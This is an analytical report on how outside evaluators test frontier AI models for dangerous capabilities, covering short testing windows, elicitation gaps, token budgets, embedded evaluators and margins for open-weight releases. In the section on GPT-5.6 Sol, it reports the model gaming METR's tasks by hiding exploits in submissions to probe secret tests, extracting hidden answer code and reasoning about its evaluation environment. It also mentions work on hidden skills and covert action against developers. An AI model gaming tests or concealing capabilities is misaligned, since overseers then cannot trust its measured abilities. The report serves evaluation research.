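Better model access can partly compensate for a short testing period. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. Evaluators who can only sample its answers would need about 100 attempts to estimate that rate to within 9 percentage points. If they can see the token probabilities, one query is enough. Token probabilities don't give the success rate on a hacking exercise this way, because success depends on a long chain of actions and evaluators have to run the whole attempt.

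More information can save evaluators time by explaining puzzling results, but a team with only a few days may not have time to read it. Extra time is a poor substitute for deeper access, because a team that can only send prompts might never find a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare phrase.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI let METR use the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version through an API. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex scaffold. METR does not list fine-tuning among its forms of access, so this was black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definition.

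METR ran the model on its standard suite. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the suite as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same ReAct scaffold. In some tasks, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

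METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon therefore depends on how it scores the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

An invented example shows why the results differ so much. A model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluators discard the five runs with cheating, the rate is two out of five, or 40%.

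The model might have solved anywhere from none to all five of those tasks without cheating, so its legitimate success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. METR's usual method gives 20%, which is reasonable for comparing models but risky for ruling out a capability. Discarding the runs instead left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which made the 71-hour estimate extremely uncertain.

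METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's own test contributed little to the conclusion, which may well be right.

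More time would have solved part of the problem. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how much a model cheats. With a few more weeks, a team could close the loopholes, rewrite the instructions and repeat the affected tasks. But it would also need new tasks, because a suite whose longest tasks take a person about a day cannot reliably measure a time horizon of 71 hours.

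METR ran the test under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. More time would not fix this weakness. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The attack on The Last Ones, AISI's practice network, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. In AISI's April 2026 tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

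AISI's usual setup for this network is fairly simple. McFadyen and colleagues describe a ReAct-style agent with a standard set of hacking tools and a way to condense its history so that it can work for up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

The model failed on AISI's other practice network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the equipment, so AISI could not tell whether it was bad at industrial attacks. A test that started the model further along would have been more informative.

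In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence on its own. If both checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more plausible. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. This is a serious problem for a developer that sends evaluators an early checkpoint and releases a later one.

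The results also show why evaluators need time for repeated attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of finishing the attack, five attempts will all fail about 17% of the time, and ten will all fail about 3% of the time. A team that had time for only five attempts could have reported that Mythos Preview could not finish the attack.

Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The successes therefore show that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but not that it could break into a well-defended one.

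### What a larger token budget buys

With Irregular, AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If *T* is the budget, *T₀* the starting budget and *g* the gain per doubling, then

**score(T) = score(T₀) + g × log₂(T / T₀)**

This invented model scores 30% with 2.5 million tokens and gains 3 points per doubling:

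| Token budget | Doublings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0 | 30% |
| 50 million | 4.3 | 43% |
| 100 million | 5.3 | 46% |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 56% |

Evaluators who stopped at 100 million tokens would put the model below a 50% threshold, while an attacker using ten times as many tokens would get it to score above that threshold. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because scores cannot exceed 100%, and AISI's runs in that study stopped at 50 million tokens. But evaluators can use it to estimate how much of the elicitation gap comes from computation.

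Raising the token budget affects time horizons more than average scores. AISI estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete 80% of tasks that are about 2 hours long, and that with 50 million tokens they do the same for tasks of about 14 hours. The past year's trend in time horizons is also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Evaluators may therefore need a larger budget for this year's models than was adequate for last year's.

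AISI has also estimated how the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the length of a task. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, an agent needed thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute and millions for an hour's work. By the same pattern, a week's work would need billions. If a safety framework covers week-long attacks, testing for them therefore requires very long runs. Evaluators can run many attempts in parallel, but this does not shorten any single attempt, and they must wait for the results before they can improve the setup.

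AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons between new and old models. Even with that limit, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks every time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. More testing time would help with this only if the team used it to build harder tasks.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten runs at 50 million tokens cost $100 and succeed twice, while ten at 100 million cost $200 and succeed three times. The cost per success rises from $50 to about $67, so the smaller budget is more efficient. But an evaluator who chose the smaller budget would miss a success that an attacker might be willing to pay for. The measure is much more useful for judging what attacks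 cost than for finding the most a model can do.

AISI is also trying to predict the results of high-budget runs from lower-budget ones. This would help when the testing window is short, especially if evaluators could check the method on older models with known results.

### METR's procedure in three weeks

Three weeks contain 15 working days, five fewer than in the Code's example. A prepared team could finish several steps of METR's procedure in that time, but probably not others.

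| Step | Does it fit? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Build and divide the tasks | Yes | The team has to do it before access begins |
| Basic fine-tuning for instructions and tools | Yes | The developer has normally done it already |
| First runs on the development set | Yes | A working scaffold and high enough rate limits |
| Fix failures and run the tasks again | Partly | The number of rounds, which long tasks reduce |
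| Fine-tune on solutions to the development tasks | Rarely | Permission, good solutions and time to repeat the tests |
| Final runs on the test set | Yes | Enough parallel capacity |
| Read every failed run | Only for small test sets | The number of readers and the length of the runs |
| Have a second team try to beat the score | No | A separate team with its own time |

In a hypothetical 15-day test, the evaluators spend two days connecting the model to their software and two on the first development runs. Each round of fixing failures and rerunning the tasks takes three days, so two rounds take them to day 10. The final runs take another two days, which leaves three for reading.

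Four people who each need 20 minutes per transcript could read 288 transcripts in those three days if they wrote no report, which is fewer than the roughly 350 failures in the earlier example of about 590 test runs. Five more days would be enough for a third round of fixes, the remaining transcripts and a day of writing. But if the developer sends a new checkpoint in the third week, the evaluators have to repeat the final runs or report on a version that the developer will not release.

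AI systems can read transcripts much faster than people can, but they are not yet a reliable replacement for human readers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which three researchers had six days on site. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One of them wrote that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong.

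The lack of fine-tuning matters most when a model may be hiding a skill, because fine-tuning often recovered the hidden skill in Roger's password-lock experiments.

METR's stopping rule has no minimum number of days, so a team could still meet it in three weeks if the model made only a few types of mistake. The team would find it harder to make the final declaration that another team would be unlikely to beat its score by much. METR said nearly the opposite about o3, commenting that more elicitation would probably raise the scores.

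### When a short test is enough

Evaluators can do much of the work before the testing window opens. AISI has been building cyber evaluations since 2023, so it doesn't have to invent a new test for every model. A team with a tested scaffold can also start its runs on the first day. But this preparation is not enough when a new model is too capable for the existing tasks, as Mythos Preview was, or finds loopholes in them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

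Evaluators can also practise on earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of these since GPT-4. A team could spend two months improving its scaffold on an early checkpoint, then test the final model in a few days. This is probably the most practical way to combine careful elicitation with a fast release, but the team still has to test the final model, because a score from the early checkpoint alone might be far too low.

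Developers have more time with their models than outsiders do, so an outside test might only need to check the developer's work. This is sensible if the outsiders receive the methods, settings and transcripts, and can repeat a sample of the runs. It is much less convincing if they receive only a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Comparing results this way might reveal a large disagreement, but it would not reveal a capability that both teams had missed.

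The distance from the threshold may matter more than any of this, because a short test calls for a larger allowance for the elicitation gap. In these invented cases, the threshold is 50%:

| Case | Measured | Gap | Later gain | Sum | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, short test | 10 | 20 | 15 | 45 | Yes |
| Stronger model, short test | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60 | No |
| Stronger model, long test | 29 | 3 | 15 | 47 | Yes |

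The short test is good enough for the weak model. For the stronger one, the developer can either do more testing or adopt the safeguards that go with the threshold. A short test is not precise enough to justify using the same 3-point gap.

A few days of testing can also show that a model is dangerous, because one complete attack is enough evidence. Short tests are therefore better suited to showing that safeguards are needed than to showing that they can be lifted.

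Charnock and colleagues doubt that teams with three weeks or less can usually do more than find obvious problems. Such teams seldom have time to design new tests, build task-specific scaffolds or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. The lack of time does the most harm when a capability is new and no test for it has been prepared. It also matters when the dangerous task is very long or the model recognises that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

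A short test can generally support releasing a minor update or a model far below the frontier. It is a weak basis for clearing a leading model in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has already declared one model Critical and scores in AISI's tests keep rising with the token budget. For such a model, the developer needs a longer test or should assume that the model has the capability.

### Longer and earlier access

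The simplest remedy is to give outside evaluators more time. However, the developer may then have to delay the release and assign staff to supervise the evaluators' access, and the model may change before a long test ends.

Giving evaluators access during training avoids some of the delay, because their work overlaps with the developer's. It also covers risks that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. By the time evaluators receive a finished model, the developer's staff and agents may have been using it for months.

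The main benefit for elicitation is that a team that follows a model through training gets practice with it, learning which scaffolds suit it and which mistakes recur. The team can also see how quickly scores rise between checkpoints, which helps in setting the margin for later gains. However, the developer has to trust the team with much more sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues think that measures such as time-limited accounts, work on the developer's premises and confidentiality agreements can control most of that risk.

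### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee, including to training runs and staff. They could start work long before a release and would not have to rely on a short testing window just before it.

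Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it has started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

Accenture has the least independence of the three. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

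Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's terms for assessors cover four areas and seven principles, and include time for OpenAI to fix problems before evaluators publish them. OpenAI then dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make embedded evaluators less effective whatever the reason for the dismissals.

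OpenAI announced its first four pilots on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the lengths of two of them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will do.

| Assessor | Length | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Find out whether models covertly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
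| Transluce | Six weeks on site | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| METR | – | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring |
| Goodfire | – | Analyse models during training and help OpenAI correct them |

Both stated periods are longer than the Code's 20 business days. Apollo's team will have about two person-years, far more than any short pre-release test allows.

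The assessors' access is narrower than an employee's. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports criticism that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

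Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they do not meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have normal access. One important protection in the terms is that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

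The pilots provide little evidence about how much elicitation a capability test needs. METR can run its own elicitation experiments on checkpoints, but it will be looking for misaligned behaviour. None of the four tasks is to find the best result a skilled attacker could get from a model in hacking or biology. An embedded team would be well placed to do that because it could use the developer's best scaffolds and see what staff had already tried.

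Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. The final declaration in METR's procedure would be a good claim to test. The embedded team could spend a month trying to beat the score and publish the difference.

### Testing after release

Evaluators can keep testing a model after deployment, and the EU Code requires signatories to give some evaluators free access to do so. METR has said that pre-deployment capability testing is not enough by itself to manage risk, so it would not consider even a much longer testing window a complete solution.

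A gradual release gives evaluators extra time while few people can use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company first released the model to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and planned a general release in the following weeks. Evaluators could use such a period to read more transcripts or repeat doubtful tests, provided the developer is willing to postpone the general release if they find a problem.

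Later testing cannot undo an attack that has already happened, and it cannot replace testing before release if a developer plans to publish the model's weights. With a closed model, the developer can still tighten safeguards or withdraw access after release, and it should decide in advance which test results would lead it to do either. For example, if it had allowed for later gains of up to 15 points and an outside team soon raised the score by 20, the original case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

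## Testing models that will be released with open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and that they can copy the model and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

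Publishing a model's weights also changes what a capability test has to measure, because attackers can fine-tune the model for a harmful task, repeat an attack as often as their budget allows, and use any scaffold invented later. Only tests run before publication can affect the decision to publish.

### A margin for the model's useful life

For a hosted model, the allowance for later gains has to last until the next test. For an open-weight model, it has to last as long as attackers find the model useful. If gains build up evenly, the rule-out test becomes

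**measured score + elicitation gap + (gain per quarter × quarters in use) < capability threshold**

In another hypothetical example, a model scores 30% against a threshold of 50%, the elicitation gap is zero, and later improvements raise its score by 4 percentage points a quarter.

| Release | Period the margin covers | Calculation | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with a new test after six months | 2 quarters | 30 + 8 = 38 | Yes |
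| Open weights, in use for three years | 12 quarters | 30 + 48 = 78 | No |

The hosted and open models are equally capable, and both reach the threshold after 15 months, but only the hosted model's developer can act in time. At six months, the hosted model scores 38% and is forecast to reach 46% six months later, so it passes again. At twelve months, it scores 46% and the forecast is 54%, which leaves the developer three months to strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that had published the weights could run the same tests, but could use them only to predict when the model would become dangerous.

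Gains of 4 points a quarter probably wouldn't continue for three years, because people tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose the gains halve each year, from 16 points in the first year to 8 in the second and 4 in the third. The open model would reach 58% after three years and still fail. If the pattern continued forever, the gains would add up to 32 points, so only a model that scored below 18% at release would stay under the threshold permanently. The decision therefore depends heavily on how fast the gains slow down, and evaluators have little evidence about that.

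It is also uncertain how long an open-weight model will remain useful to attackers. They may keep using it until they have something better, which could be long after the developer has moved on. A cheap model may stay useful for longer than its score suggests because attackers can run it many times. At advertised prices, AISI calculated that one 100-million-token attempt at its practice network The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run independently had a 2% chance of success, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded.

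### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the most thorough published test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, in August 2025. Its standard automated tests had confirmed that the default version of the larger model stayed below the indicative thresholds for High capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make that model.

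"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. The description is much more precise than any in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and other developers could adopt it as a standard.

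The team made a version of the model that almost never refused, then used OpenAI's own methods to train separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version on specialist material and to use a web browser better. For the cybersecurity version, they used 264 hacking exercises for training and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. The team left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from High capability in that area.

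| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain on professional-level exercises, within the margin of error |
| Against OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Against other open-weight models | Generally the strongest, but clearly ahead on only one of four tests | Not compared |
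| Against people | Still below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline |

SecureBio also helped run four biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

In cybersecurity, no version completed any of the practice networks without hints. Other techniques, such as letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added no more than 4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to reach a 75% success rate. They thought making this number of attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws offline, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

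According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area, even after the extra training. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance in biology, because METR (2025), which reviewed the study, describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold. The model had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols. A model slightly weaker than o3 may be below the threshold when tested, but the margin is small, and three years of improvements could take it over.

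OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its fine-tuning work instead of repeating it, because the fine-tuning took so many resources. OpenAI says it shared transcripts and details of its approach over several weeks and collected structured recommendations. METR made 17, including several about ProtocolQA because the classification could depend on that test. OpenAI adopted nine and explained to METR why it had rejected the others. The review was a sensible use of the assessors' time, but they could not learn from the documents alone whether their own fine-tuning would have produced a stronger model.

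Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the true maximum. Their training sets were fairly small, their scaffolds were basic, and someone could add back some of the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The cyber results look especially likely to change with better scaffolds, because most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. A later scaffold could fix some of these weaknesses, but the study doesn't account for that.

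OpenAI's study also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology. Later figures from CAISI suggest that its lead may have been larger in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 35.5% for DeepSeek R1-0528. On CVE-Bench, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and DeepSeek 36.0%. These figures do not show that the release was dangerous, because both models were well behind GPT-5. However, OpenAI's study did not establish that gpt-oss added little to the hacking ability of open models.

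### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

Most other published tests of leading open-weight models come from outside evaluators, who usually begin testing after the weights are public. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists three reports on Chinese models, all from the first half of 2025 and all produced without the developers' involvement. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives the fullest account of elicitation. METR calls its later tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models preliminary.

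The American institute CAISI has tested more of these models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* covers its 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI has since published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). It also worked with its British counterpart, UK AISI, on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

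The table uses a dash for each missing detail. CAISI's weighted tokens count input tokens at a fraction of the rate for output tokens.

| Evaluator and model | Scaffold | Effort | Fine-tuning to raise capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Triframe; AIDE for AI research tasks | Under a week of elicitation; up to 8 million tokens per run on general tasks | None | About 7 months behind |
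| CAISI: three DeepSeek models, 2025 | – | 19 benchmarks | – | Furthest behind in software and cybersecurity |
| CAISI: Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025 | – | 8 capability benchmarks | – | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on software and cyber tasks |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | ReAct | 0.5 to 1 million weighted tokens per agent task | None reported | About 8 months behind overall |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2, 2026 | ReAct | The same budgets; 300 messages per exploit task | None reported | Similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks |
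| AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | – | Five attempts of 2.5 million tokens on short tasks; ten of up to 100 million on The Last Ones | None reported | 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks |
| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3, 2026 | – | Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones | None reported | Finished the network once |

METR's test of DeepSeek-R1 shows how much these evaluators may have missed. In less than a week, METR noticeably improved the agent on its development tasks, and it expected more scaffolding and training to help further. R1 sometimes invented the output of tools it had never run, or returned several commands when the instructions asked for one. METR thought basic training for agent work could significantly improve R1's performance. Its 2024 guidelines require such training, so the result was a low estimate by METR's own standard. Limited staff may be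 part of the reason, since *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or skip them.

CAISI instead aimed to compare models fairly, so it kept scaffolds and token budgets consistent and used the settings each developer recommended. Such a test can show which model performs better, but not how much capability a determined attacker could draw out of either one. Even a small change to the setup affected results, as GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a short prompt from Z.ai.

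CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place. This probably made little difference in cybersecurity, where the model refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. In biology, CAISI measured how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. AISI's analysis covers only cybersecurity. So neither institute's published assessment includes an equivalent of OpenAI's worst-case biology test, even though GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

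AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, but this range understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails on long attacks. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. On The Last Ones, which tests a long attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model.

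AISI did not try any special elicitation and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models as a result, but the size of the underestimate is hard to know without trying. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the network and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might help a lot with planning. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often completed the early stages of an attack but never a whole scenario, which fits either explanation.

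The two institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be published. The developer, Moonshot AI, made the hosted model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes released their assessment on 23 July, having run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time.

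Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a later test on a copy of the model that Irregular ran itself. The model was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting known techniques and building its own tools.

### Marginal risk

A fixed threshold of 50% for three years does not account for changes in the rest of the world. Defenders will fix flaws and use AI themselves, and attackers will have other models to choose from. On this view, only the risk that the new model adds, called the marginal risk, matters.

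If better defences raise the dangerous score in the example by 3 points a quarter, the threshold reaches 86% after three years and the open model passes at 78%. If they raise it by only 2 points a quarter, the threshold reaches 74% and the model fails. The objection is therefore a good one wherever defences improve fast enough. But a hospital with old equipment may improve its defences much more slowly than a bank, and people cannot patch their bodies against a pathogen as they patch software. A developer that counts on better defences should have to show evidence for them, as it must for its capability scores.

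Rival models complicate the calculation more. If a stronger open model appears after one year, attackers may abandon the old one, and a margin of 16 points is then enough for the old model to pass at 46%. The developer of the stronger model can make the same argument about its own successor. Each release looks acceptable because a stronger one will replace it, even though the best model available to attackers keeps improving.

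The same thing can happen without any forecasts. Suppose the best open model scores 40% and the next three releases score 44%, 48% and 52%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the third model crosses the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

The comparison also has to use models that attackers could actually misuse. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that rarely refused biology requests, as an upper bound on what someone could get from o3 by bypassing its safeguards. If those safeguards worked at all, attackers could get less than this from o3, so the comparison understates how much gpt-oss added to what they could do. The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks but did not fine-tune the others.

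GLM-5.2 shows how far absolute and marginal judgements can differ. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with classifiers screening its traffic because it could not rule out High cyber capability. Four months later, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's short tasks, and its developer cannot screen what attackers do with it on their own computers. Although the similar scores do not prove that GLM-5.2 would meet OpenAI's threshold, they suggest that a developer applying OpenAI's rule would have needed a good reason to publish the weights.

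### Using closed models as a forecast

Because open models trail closed ones, a developer could estimate how much an open model will improve after release from how much an older closed model with similar scores has improved since its own release. For GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the older model would be Opus 4.6. People had already spent four months building scaffolds for Opus 4.6, and evaluators could measure how much those scaffolds improved its performance.

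This would replace a guess with evidence, but the record is only as long as the lag. In the three-year example, 4 to 7 months of data would cover 5 to 9 of the 48 points. An older closed model has a longer record but may respond differently to new scaffolds. The record also leaves out most of what attackers could achieve by fine-tuning, because outsiders never had the closed model's weights.

The lag varies with the test. V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, but CAISI estimated a lag of eight months on benchmarks it had fixed in advance. Kimi K3 first completed The Last Ones about three months after a closed model did. However, its average of 17 steps is closer to the 16 that AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier.

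The gap between open and closed models also changes over time. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using external data, gives 4 to 8 months and says the gap had narrowed over two years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a forum post on one machine-learning benchmark, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 and had not caught up with OpenAI's o1 after 11 months. AISI cautions that its own measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

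An attacker can shrink an open model's lag behind closed models by making extra attempts. A forum user called louismegatron calculated from METR's older data that a Chinese model run twice would match most of its closed rivals. The calculation is informal, and a second attempt does not help with tasks the model can never do. But a hacker would get much of this benefit, and nobody would monitor the repeated runs.

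The forecast is more useful as a warning than as a safety margin. When a closed model reaches a dangerous level of capability, defenders have perhaps a few months before an open model reaches it too, and developers of open models know which tests to prepare.

### Whether almost every release would fail

If scores rise by 4 points a quarter, only a model that scored below 2% could pass a three-year test. AISI lists the benefits that a ban on most open releases would remove: users can keep their data private, adapt an open model to their own work and rely on it not changing, and researchers can do some safety work that requires the weights.

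The 2% limit comes from the harshest version of the example. If the gains halve each year, the limit rises to 22%. Worst-case fine-tuning before release, which Meta also requires for open models, can reduce the uncertainty further. Suppose it raises the measured score from 30% to 36%, and the evaluators find good reason to expect only 10 more points over the model's useful life. The total is 46%, and the model passes with a higher measured score than before. However, the evaluators need evidence for the 10 points, because a failed attempt to improve the score in one month is weak evidence of what thousands of people will find in three years.

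A developer could also host the model before releasing its weights, as both NIST and the EU Code suggest. In the example, after a year of hosting, the developer would know whether the gains were 4 points a quarter or closer to 1. At 1 point a quarter, the score would be 34% after that year and 46% after three more. The delay would also give defenders time to prepare. Kimi K3's planned 11 days between hosted access and publication were too short to measure quarterly gains or to let defenders prepare.

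Some models would still fail, which is reasonable for the most severe risks. The case for a full lifetime margin is strongest in biology, where one successful attack could be catastrophic and defences improve slowly. In cybersecurity, a developer can reasonably allow for better defences and for stronger rival models that already exist, but not for rival models that may appear later. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability, and call for research into models that resist harmful fine-tuning and for stronger defences in society. If the research succeeds, developers will have smaller gains to allow for, and if society's defences improve, the threshold will be higher.

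### Testing after publication

Evaluators who have a model's weights can test it without a deadline or anyone's permission. They can fine-tune it, repeat a long attack hundreds of times and spend months on a scaffold, all of which are hard to fit into a pre-deployment window. So far they have made little use of these options. METR spent a week on elicitation, and AISI used its standard setup.

Tests run after a model's release can't prevent that release, but they could improve the next release decision. A published model never changes, so evaluators can keep retesting it with new scaffolds to measure later gains. Closed models are less suitable because developers update and retire them. If evaluators had retested gpt-oss this way since August 2025, developers would now have more than a year of data on how much a model gains after publication, and could check whether OpenAI's worst-case estimate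 was pessimistic enough.
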